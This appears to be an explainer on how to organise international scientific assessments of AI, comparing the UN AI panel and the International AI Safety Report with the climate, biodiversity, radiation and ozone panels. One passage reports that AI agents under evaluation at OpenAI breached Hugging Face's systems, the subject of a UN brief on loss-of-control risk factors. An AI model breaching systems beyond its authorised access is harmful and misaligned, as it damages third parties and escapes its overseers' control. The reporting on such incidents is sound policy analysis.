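# How to organise international scientific assessments of AI: UN panel, summit report or institute network

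## What an international scientific assessment of AI is and which ones exist

An international scientific assessment of AI is a structured review of what existing research shows about the technology's capabilities, benefits and risks, written by a group of experts for policymakers in many governments. Two such assessments are running in 2026. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 members, whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

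### What the experts do and what they leave to others

The people who write an assessment read and compare existing research rather than running new experiments. They decide how far to trust the findings and report where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody knows yet.

A passage on jobs in the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) shows how an assessment compares and interprets published research. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark. The panel took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That judgement is open to dispute, since two studies with different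 data can disagree for reasons unrelated to institutions. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel added that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the shape of AI's effects on labour markets.

An international scientific assessment draws on tests of advanced AI systems run by other organisations. These include government AI safety and security institutes and private groups such as METR. For example, the UN panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel relied on METR's measurements for this finding and did not repeat them.

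Unlike a government's own science adviser, who has one client and may tell that client what to do, an international assessment has many clients who want different things. Its authors therefore usually promise to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive": they inform governments' choices without telling them what to choose. Governments bargain over those choices elsewhere. The UN panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. Legislatures and regulators make binding rules, such as the European Union's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

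Informing and advising are hard to separate in practice. The panel's preliminary report describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and it names investments that would help countries lagging behind. A reader could fairly call this mild advice.

### Why governments want a shared assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to examine the most capable AI models themselves. Development is also highly concentrated. According to figures the panel cites, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of the total.

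The firms also hold much of the evidence. They largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the test data that the firms choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. The panel concluded that without independent third-party assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on the firms' goodwill.

A shared assessment helps more with the lack of expertise than with the secrecy. It gives a country with few AI specialists the same reading of the evidence, on the same day, as the United States or China, but it does not by itself give anyone access to companies' internal information. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the Safety Report in its first year relied on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in proprietary or classified data.

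Governments also have a diplomatic motive for commissioning these assessments. According to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary who commissioned the Safety Report, told reporters that it had to reflect the importance of international co-operation in building an evidence-based understanding of the risks. Pouget and colleagues argue more generally that shared scientific understanding was necessary, though not sufficient, for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. Three cases picked with hindsight are weak evidence that it is necessary. The weaker claim that governments bargain more easily when they are not also arguing about the facts is enough to explain why they keep commissioning these reports.

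The task is harder for AI than it was in those fields. AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, as Pouget and colleagues note, and they affect national strategic interests more directly. The UN panel also identifies a timing problem it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide.

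### Four criteria for judging an assessment

Four qualities help in comparing one design with another:

- Credibility: whether scientists regard the findings as sound.
- Legitimacy: whether governments and publics accept the process as fair and entitled to speak to them.
- Inclusiveness: how wide a range of countries, disciplines and interests takes part.
- Responsiveness: how soon an assessment can report on a new development.

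The concepts of credibility and legitimacy come from research on how environmental science reaches, or fails to reach, decision-makers. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. The group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the argument widely known. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication.

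Cash and colleagues found that scientific information influences decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient. Salient means relevant to a choice that the user actually faces. Each audience judges these attributes for itself, so the same document can be credible to one reader and not to another. People who cannot check the science judge it by who took part and whether interests seemed to drive the result. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and the parties largely ignored it.

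This scheme partly covers inclusiveness and responsiveness, since audiences judge legitimacy by who participated, and information loses salience if it arrives too early or too late. For AI, it makes sense to treat the two separately because they conflict so strongly. Pouget and colleagues argue that political support around the world depends on including a broad range of participants, but that each addition makes the assessment slower and its purpose less clear.

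Cash and colleagues observed that rules protecting an assessment's credibility by limiting who takes part can damage its legitimacy. For example, the founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave priority to credibility, through peer review and rigorous vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries soon asked why so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world were involved.

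The framework came from work on aquifers and fisheries, but it has transferred reasonably well to other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for instance, applies it to health. However, Cash and colleagues admitted that they had found no formula for balancing the three attributes. Their successful cases also involved users and scientists who could meet often. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers told the modellers which questions to answer, in a collaboration that began in the 1970s. An assessment addressed to every government in the world lacks that kind of regular contact. The criteria are useful for finding weaknesses in a design, but they are a poor way to work out which design is best.

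### The two assessments and how they came about

The Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU, was already researching a range of AI topics when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The release turned attention to the most advanced systems, and a year later, at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned a report on them with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The report has stayed limited to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task, such as the large models behind chatbots and agents. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of these systems. More than 100 experts contributed to it and had full discretion over the content, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

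The UN panel grew out of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 to give him policy advice. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a permanent scientific panel and a permanent global dialogue on governing AI. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and created the panel and the dialogue a year later through General Assembly resolution 79/325. The panel's subject is broader than the Safety Report's, covering opportunities as well as risks and all kinds of non-military AI.

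| Date | Summit line | UN line |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The British government commissions the Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit | |
| May 2024 | Interim Safety Report, for the AI Seoul Summit | |
| September 2024 | | The advisory body publishes its final report, recommending a scientific panel; member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report, ahead of the Paris summit in February | |
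| August 2025 | | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, creating the panel and the Global Dialogue |
| February 2026 | Second full Safety Report | The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members |
| March 2026 | | The panel holds its first meeting and elects Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| July 2026 | | Preliminary report, followed within a week by the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
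| September 2026 | | First thematic brief, a short paper on a single issue |
| May 2027 (planned) | | Second Global Dialogue, in New York, with the panel's next annual report |

The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026. The panel, which had first met only four months earlier, delivered a document it called preliminary. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) postponed the first comprehensive report to 2027 and described the July document as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Safety Report had already appeared in two full editions by then, so this description is accurate only if "global" is read strictly and "opportunities" is emphasised.

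The September brief appears to be the newest publication from either body as of early December 2026. It concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel announced the brief under the title *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) and released an advance unedited version so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week.

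### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who sets up or judges an assessment of this kind faces a series of decisions, and the early ones narrow the later ones. One is how much control governments should have over the text. In the climate panel, government delegates approve the summary line by line, while other panels give the experts final approval. This choice affects which organisation should host the assessment. The UN, the AI summits, the network of government safety institutes, the OECD (38 mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, would each bring different members, funding and political difficulties.

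The designer must also decide who picks the authors and what keeps them independent of the governments and companies they write about. Another decision is what counts as evidence, which matters a good deal because much of the important research on AI is never peer reviewed. The designer must then decide how often to publish and whether one body should do all this. Pouget and colleagues thought in 2024 that no single institution could meet the competing demands, and recommended two reports with different strengths. Two now exist, but the UN's differs from the one they had in mind. They wanted governments to be deeply involved in producing it, whereas the UN panel's findings don't need any government's approval.

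## Letting governments approve the text: the climate, biodiversity and chemicals panels

The 195 member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) must agree on every sentence of the short summary that ministers and journalists read, a procedure called line-by-line approval. Governments borrowed much of this design for a biodiversity panel in 2012 and for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in 2025. The climate panel has used line-by-line approval for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to study how it changes a text and what governments give in return.

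### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 and are still its parent bodies. The member states meet about twice a year as a plenary, which decides by consensus on reports, rules and money. They elect a bureau of 34 scientists to lead the work for one assessment cycle. A small secretariat in Geneva organises the meetings, and governments pay for the work through voluntary contributions to a trust fund, which spends several million Swiss francs a year. The IPCC does not pay its authors. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). Each writes a report that can exceed 1,000 pages, and a synthesis report combines the three. Pouget and colleagues say a cycle lasts five to seven years, though the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023.

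Governments start a cycle by deciding which reports they want and when. Officials and researchers then draft an outline at a scoping meeting, with chapter titles and a few indicative points under each, and the plenary approves it. According to De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, delegates already spend much of their time at this stage weighing individual terms. Oil producers, for instance, have sometimes objected to "fossil fuel". The outline leaves authors much freedom in how they treat a topic, but a topic that governments keep out of it is presumably hard to add later.

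Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors. The bureau chooses among the nominees mainly for expertise, but also considers region, gender and discipline. For the sixth cycle, it picked 721 experts from 90 countries out of 2,858 nominations (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*). A researcher who worked on one IPCC report writes in *Anthropology News* that having authors from many countries makes the later approval easier, especially when they know policymakers in their home countries.

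The authors then write on their own. Outside experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. The last cycle covered 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and drew almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. Even a report on a single topic takes two years from the first authors' meeting to approval. The IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* scheduled the first authors' meeting for a special report on cities in March 2025, an eight-week expert review of the first draft that autumn, and an eight-week review of the second draft by experts and governments in mid-2026. Governments are to comment on the summary between December 2026 and February 2027 and approve it over five days in March 2027.

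At an approval session, which usually lasts a week, government delegates go through the draft one sentence at a time with authors and bureau members. Any delegation can ask for a change, and the authors say whether the new wording still fits the underlying chapters. Disputes that the full room cannot settle go to a "contact group", with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, or to informal talks in the corridor. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If delegates cannot agree, the rules allow a footnote that records the disagreement, but De Pryck and Hulme report that delegates dislike seeing their countries named in one. Governments can also agree to delete the passage.

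Authors also have some power, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, and because they can threaten to leave. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

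Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters and the longer technical summary without discussing each line. According to the IPCC (2024), acceptance signifies that this material is comprehensive, objective and balanced. After acceptance, the authors may make only editorial corrections and changes that bring the chapters into line with the approved summary. The chapters may therefore have to change to match the summary, even though the summary is required to reflect them.

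### How approval changes the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most detailed study of the procedure. It compared the draft that governments received with the final version for all eight summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth cycles, published in 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. For the 2014 summary on impacts, the study also classified each of the 886 revisions by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session opened, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The earlier revisions mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance made up 15% of purposes during the session, compared with 6% before it, while rigour fell from 18% to 10%.

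Going by these numbers, governments mostly add to a summary, and much of the rewriting happens before the approval session begins. But a word count does not distinguish a useful explanation from a caveat that weakens a finding. The people who classified the revisions had also worked on the summary, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote it.

The 2007 summary on impacts lost 47 words for every 100 it gained, and the 2014 summary on mitigation lost 33. None of the other six summaries lost more than 17. Participants remembered the approval sessions for those two summaries as unusually tense. Mach and colleagues could not tell whether the tension caused the cuts or whether heavy rewriting beforehand had made the sessions tense.

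The cuts to the mitigation summary became the best-known case against line-by-line approval. Governments removed figures that showed greenhouse gas emissions by region and by income group, and a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and sorting countries by income shows whose emissions are growing, which bears directly on who should cut them. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. The analysis by income group survived in the technical summary, where fewer people would see it. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, publicly criticised governments' changes to his section. He later protested, in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, that he had meant only that section and that journalists had wrongly presented his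 complaint as an attack on the whole IPCC.

A hard dispute can also make the text longer. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions. These are the basis of the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. *Changing climate change* describes this as among the most controversial topics of the session and reportedly the last on which governments agreed. The chapter's authors had noticed the objections during the review and prepared the chapter with them in mind. The finding stayed in, and by Mach and colleagues' count the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

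Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used records of the climate panel's fifth and sixth cycles to see which states supported or opposed individual draft statements. The main split was between older industrial powers such as the United States and newer ones such as China and India, rather than between large emitters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The large emitters disagreed over whom the text singled out as responsible. They disagreed less over statements where the science was still uncertain. Hai suggests that they can then agree to stress the uncertainty, which weakens the case for any costly agreement, though he calls this part of the evidence only suggestive. If the pattern holds outside climate science, AI assessments may be prone to it too, because a great deal about AI is uncertain and the leading powers might well find vague wording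 convenient.

Hai also describes a consequential deletion during the sixth cycle, when fossil fuel producers succeeded in removing references to the need to phase out fossil fuels. China had suggested "the phase down of unabated coal power" as a replacement, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase gone. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, then presiding over the UN climate conference, said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out, and a spokesperson defended this as quoting the science. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* reports that references to fossil fuels and meat consumption were similarly removed, and that language favouring carbon removal technologies was added.

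Written comments, which governments send in before the session, leave a better record than the debates do. Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary and analysed 3,646 of them. The summary's authors incorporated 31% in some form, and 8% led to a deletion. Some comments sought clarification rather than political influence. The United States, for example, asked why solar panels had half the market share of onshore wind turbines when the installed capacity was the same, and the authors added an explanation. They also deleted the word "potential" at India's request, but kept "plant-based diets" when Argentina wanted "low carbon options" instead.

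Some governments had more influence than others, though. The United States sent the most comments, 540, and authors incorporated 37% of them. Crippa and Bayer found that authors were more likely to incorporate comments from the country where they worked. They attribute this to academics' career interests, such as government appointments and research funding, because authors employed by governments did not show the same favouritism. However, when they ran an experiment asking IPCC authors to judge comments from different countries, they found no bias. They think the experiment was too simple to reproduce the real incentives, and their explanation remains unproven.

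### Whether the IPCC understates risk

Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. But in 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that IPCC assessments had under-predicted some features of global warming because scientists are trained to be restrained and sceptical and fear looking alarmist, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In its 2007 report, for example, the IPCC gave a range for future sea-level rise that left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it judged that too little was known to quantify them. Removing government approval would not address this kind of caution.

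Governments can add to this caution. De Pryck and Hulme cite research on the early IPCC in which observers documented numerous attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to delay action by turning the debate towards the remaining uncertainties. It is hard to establish how much each source of caution contributes, because authors look through the written comments for governments' red lines and sometimes censor themselves as a result. A comparison of drafts, like the one by Mach and colleagues, cannot detect statements that authors were afraid to include in any draft.

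### What approval obtains from governments

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a government cannot easily disown a finding it has approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that all governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Participants generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the climate negotiations. Campaigners have also relied on this approval when citing the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

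A government can approve a text and back away from it almost at once. When the IPCC approved its special report on 1.5 °C of warming in October 2018, the United States asked for a note in the record that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the UN climate conference two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Approval will not restrain a government that is willing to look inconsistent, but it may be enough to restrain many others, since they would have to explain away their own consent.

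Mach and colleagues make a more modest claim that seems easier to defend: authors responded more fully to governments' concerns when they had to address them face to face, and delegates went home with a text whose meaning they had debated for days. Consensus gives the text much of its authority but also gives every member a veto, which is why Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that an AI panel decide by a two-thirds vote.

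### The biodiversity panel's variations

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) keeps the IPCC's main features: a plenary of governments, a bureau and a summary that governments approve. Unlike the IPCC, its plenary chooses subjects from requests sent in by governments and the biodiversity treaties. This makes an assessment less likely to go unread for lack of interest, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment did. One of the first IPBES assessments covered pollinators and food production, a much narrower subject than anything an IPCC working group covers. IPBES forms a group of experts for each assessment and dissolves it afterwards.

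IPBES also accepts a wider range of evidence, including the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, much of which never appears in a journal. For a subject like pollination, this makes its assessments more accurate as well as fairer, because people who have kept bees or gathered honey in one place for generations may have noticed changes that no scientist recorded. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, IPBES assessments take about three years, compared with six or seven for an IPCC cycle.

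The difference in speed more likely comes from how the reports are organised than from lighter government control of IPBES. IPBES can finish one report at a time, whereas an IPCC cycle must deliver three very large ones and a synthesis that depends on them. Pouget and colleagues describe IPBES approval as typically less detailed than the IPCC's, but IPBES rules define approval in the same way, as line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus.

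External reviewers who reported in 2019, at the end of IPBES's first work programme, thought well of its assessments. Their main advice was that the platform should do more than write them, since good reports were not enough to change policy. This qualifies the ownership argument, because governments had asked for the reports and approved the summaries, and the reviewers still wanted to see more effect.

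### The chemicals panel: the same choice again

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided that chemicals, waste and pollution should also have a scientific panel. Governments negotiated for three years and founded it in June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay. Although they had seen the IPCC struggle, they chose an intergovernmental panel, run by a plenary of member states with a bureau and an interdisciplinary committee of experts beneath it. Besides writing assessments, the panel is to look for new problems and help countries build their own expertise.

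The founding meeting did not finish the rules of procedure, the conflict-of-interest policy or the procedures for preparing and clearing reports, and left them to the new plenary. Governments had thus agreed that they would be in charge before they agreed how they would exercise control over a report's text.

Only two months later, the General Assembly created the UN panel on AI and gave governments no say over its findings. Many of the same foreign ministries took part in both decisions, so neither shows what governments want from scientific panels in general. One plausible reason for the difference is that several binding treaties already regulate chemicals and waste, while AI has no comparable set of global treaties yet. A finding that a substance is dangerous can lead fairly directly to a ban that a country must obey, so governments with chemical industries would want a say over it.

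### Delay, absence and withdrawal

A panel of this kind usually fails by dropping a passage, as in 2014, or by publishing late. It seldom publishes something false, because its authors can refuse to sign it. The delay in the IPCC's current cycle, the seventh, is unprecedented in the panel's history.

Governments disagree about when the climate panel should publish its three working group reports. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will complete a second "global stocktake", a review of their collective progress, at a climate conference in late 2028. One group of governments wants all three reports in time for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting was the sixth since the start of 2024 at which governments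 failed to agree on a schedule, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it.

There are reasonable arguments for going slower. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so finishing in time for the stocktake would mean writing the reports in less than three years. Of the four options she lists from Addis Ababa, two would deliver the last report in September or October 2028, and the others in February or July 2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even under the faster options the reports on impacts and mitigation would arrive too late for that phase, though in time for the political decisions at the end of the year.

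The dispute now affects the budget too. In Lima in late 2025, governments could agree only on a one-year budget, which Climate Analytics (2025) described as a last resort. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* reports that at the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, Saudi Arabia insisted on discussing the schedule and warned that putting it off might leave the budget without approval. By December the IPCC had no budget for 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without one the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has.

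Governments met online in the first week of December and agreed on a partial budget, which Skea called a "severe compromise". They again postponed talks on the schedule, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC said in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, telling the newspaper *Le Figaro* that this was "misleading". He said the work could go on, but under very difficult conditions.

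Long and frequent negotiations also weaken the claim that everyone has agreed, because when some delegates are absent, consensus means only that nobody still present objected. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections, power cuts and time differences would make the online session in December hard for them. Fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* (2026) on the session. At an earlier meeting in Hangzhou in 2025, some delegates missed the final decisions.

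In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that by the end of March the withdrawal had put the IPCC's budget under significant pressure. The withdrawal removes a government that had often objected to findings, but also one of the largest sources of money and comments. It also means that the world's second-largest emitter can say it never agreed to the next report. American researchers can still write for the IPCC because observer organisations may also nominate authors.

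## Leaving sign-off to the experts: the radiation and ozone panels

Governments commission assessments of radiation and of the ozone layer but leave the final text to scientists. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has worked this way since 1955. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has had expert panels since its first years. Both systems avoid the climate panel's bargaining over sentences, but they operate under conditions that AI mostly lacks.

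### How the radiation committee works

The General Assembly created UNSCEAR when the nuclear powers were testing weapons in the open air, and in 1973 it asked the committee to cover radiation from all sources. The Assembly decides which countries belong. The committee began with 15 members, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Egypt. It has had 31 since 2021, when the Assembly invited Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates to join. Each member state appoints a delegation of scientists, and the delegations normally meet in Vienna for a week each year.

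UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) illustrates the routine. In 2020 the committee began updating its estimates of how much radiation the public receives. An expert group of 57 people from 20 countries reviewed the literature published since 2007, data from eight international and regional organisations, and measurements from 61 governments. The delegations discussed the draft in May 2024, agreed on modifications and approved it for publication.

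The new estimate of the average yearly dose from natural sources was 3.0 millisieverts, up from 2.4. The rise does not necessarily mean that people were receiving more radiation, because the committee had improved its methods and widened its data on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Its radon figures now covered more than 60% of the world's population, up from less than 40%. The committee depends on governments for such data, and fewer than a third of UN members supplied any this time.

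Pouget and colleagues describe governments as reviewing UNSCEAR's drafts without approving them. This is true of the 162 UN members outside the committee and of the General Assembly, which receives the reports and acknowledges them in a resolution. It is less clearly true of the committee's 31 members, whose delegations approve each report. The delegates are scientists, but their governments chose them, so UNSCEAR's independence seems to rest partly on the habit of sending scientists rather than diplomats.

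It also depends on a narrow remit. The committee estimates doses and their effects on health and the environment, and leaves safety limits to others. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Health Organization and other bodies use its findings when they write international safety standards, which influence national law. The committee still gives some advice. In its 2024 report, it wrote that the risk of a second cancer should not by itself put patients off radiotherapy.

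UNSCEAR costs very little to run. Its secretariat had eight posts at the end of 2025 and an approved regular budget of about $1.2 million for that year, according to the UN internal auditors' *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (OIOS, 2026). Some member states add voluntary contributions, and governments lend many of the experts.

### The Fukushima report from commission to reception

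In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. UNSCEAR was able to begin a two-year assessment in May without waiting for a vote by the General Assembly, which endorsed the work in December (World Nuclear News, *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation*). Eighteen countries offered more than 80 experts free of charge, according to an account that Kearney (2014) republished.

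The national delegations examined the draft in May 2013 and recommended changes. The chair, Carl-Magnus Larsson, said the report had the committee's "full confidence", according to the UN Information Service. But Belgium's delegates complained that everything in the draft seemed to play down the consequences of the accident, according to *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest* (Molitor, 2013).

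Larsson presented the summary to a committee of the General Assembly that October. The UN press report (United Nations, 2013) shows how freely governments can respond to a text they did not have to agree on. Japan, itself a member of UNSCEAR, objected that the summary gave reasons why the workers' internal exposure might have been underestimated but left out reasons why it might have been overestimated. Its delegate, speaking on instructions from his capital, asked the scientists "to give balance" in the full report. India's delegate found the assessment reassuring and added that regulators' exposure limits were several times lower than the doses at which significant harm had been shown. China's delegate called for the vigorous development of nuclear energy and told "the country concerned" to fulfil its responsibilities.

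The full report followed in April 2014. According to the UN Information Service's *Increase in Cancer Unlikely following Fukushima Exposure* (2014), the committee expected no discernible change in cancer rates or hereditary disease. It saw a theoretical possibility of more thyroid cancer among the most exposed children and wanted doctors to keep watching for it. It found the workers' reported doses broadly consistent with its own assessments, with some uncertainty about the early phase of the accident. It is unclear from this wording whether Japan's request had any effect. But Japan, which had no formal veto, was able to press for changes between the summary and the full report as a member of the body it was lobbying.

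The critics were mostly outside government. Japan Times' *Human rights experts rap U.N. report on Fukushima radiation* (2013) records the objections of Anand Grover, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health. Physicians from 19 national branches of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) published a critique, and Alex Rosen, one of its lead authors, told IPPNW (2014) that UNSCEAR consisted of delegates from nuclear states with vested interests. In *A Letter Hand-delivered to the UN and UNSCEAR* (Human Rights Now, 2014), 43 civil society groups asked for a revised report, a new mandate and seats for scientists critical of nuclear activities.

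Keith Baverstock, a former adviser to the World Health Organization, made a different complaint to BCCJ Acumen (2015). He said that the report was late and that the committee left out a four-day delay in applying the agreed measures to protect the public, on the grounds that this was a political matter. If he is right about why, the narrow remit led the committee to omit something that people in Fukushima had good reason to care about.

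The committee's scientific findings have held up fairly well. Gillian Hirth, then its chair, told the UN Information Service (2021) that a later review had found no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident. However, the committee was checking its own work, and a small number of extra cancers could occur without showing up in national statistics. Japan's Ministry of the Environment presents the report in its public information, and UNSCEAR (2015) considered that the Assembly and governments had received it well.

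So the report had credibility with most governments but lacked legitimacy with some of the people it was about. Those critics objected that governments, several of them with nuclear industries, had picked the scientists. They never asked for governments to approve the text, and expert sign-off does not answer their objection. Expert sign-off also did not make the report especially quick. Nearly three years passed between the start of work and full publication, about as long as the biodiversity panel takes with government approval.

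### How the ozone panels answer governments' questions

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties (the countries that have joined the treaty) to assess its controls starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report.

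The UN Environment Programme started with four panels in 1988. Two of them merged in 1990, and the three that remain divide the work by subject, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel, with hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer and its links with climate.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss does to human health and the environment.
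- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) covers substitutes, costs, production, emissions and the uses that the parties might exempt from a ban.

This division lets a government dispute the cost of a substitute without reopening the question of whether the ozone layer is thinning.

The parties can also put questions to the panels between regular assessments by adopting a decision at one of their meetings. The technology panel often answers through a task force of its own members and outside experts, which usually lasts no more than a year. In 2022, for example, the parties commissioned a study on topping up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty. They asked for figures in time to decide on the sum for specific years, and IISD reported that the panel's task force would lay the groundwork for the negotiations.

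Governments receive the answer as the experts wrote it. The experts work by consensus and must reflect minority views. The technology panel may attach comments to a committee's finished report, but it cannot change the text beyond corrections that the committee's chairs accept. Governments word the questions, nominate and appoint the panel's members for terms of up to four years, and decide what to do with the findings. The panel does not recommend policy, though it may give technical recommendations when the parties specifically ask for them.

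### Experts from the regulated industries

The technology panel and its five technical committees each have about 20 members. The committees cover foams, fire suppression, the pesticide methyl bromide, medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration. Engineers who make or use such products are often the people who know whether a new gas cools as well as the old one, what it costs and how soon a factory could make it, so the panel accepts members who work with the industries that the treaty regulates. Helen Tope, who co-chairs the committee on medical uses and chemicals, disclosed to the Ozone Secretariat that she works as a consultant to governments, industry and other organisations. Marta Pizano, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, has been involved with users of the pesticide, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*.

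Nobody can rerun the assessments without these members, so it is hard to measure how much they improved the reports. The gain should be largest on cost and feasibility, where published research tends to lag behind what companies know. The risk of bias is also largest there, because an engineer whose employer sells one substitute has a reason to find fault with another.

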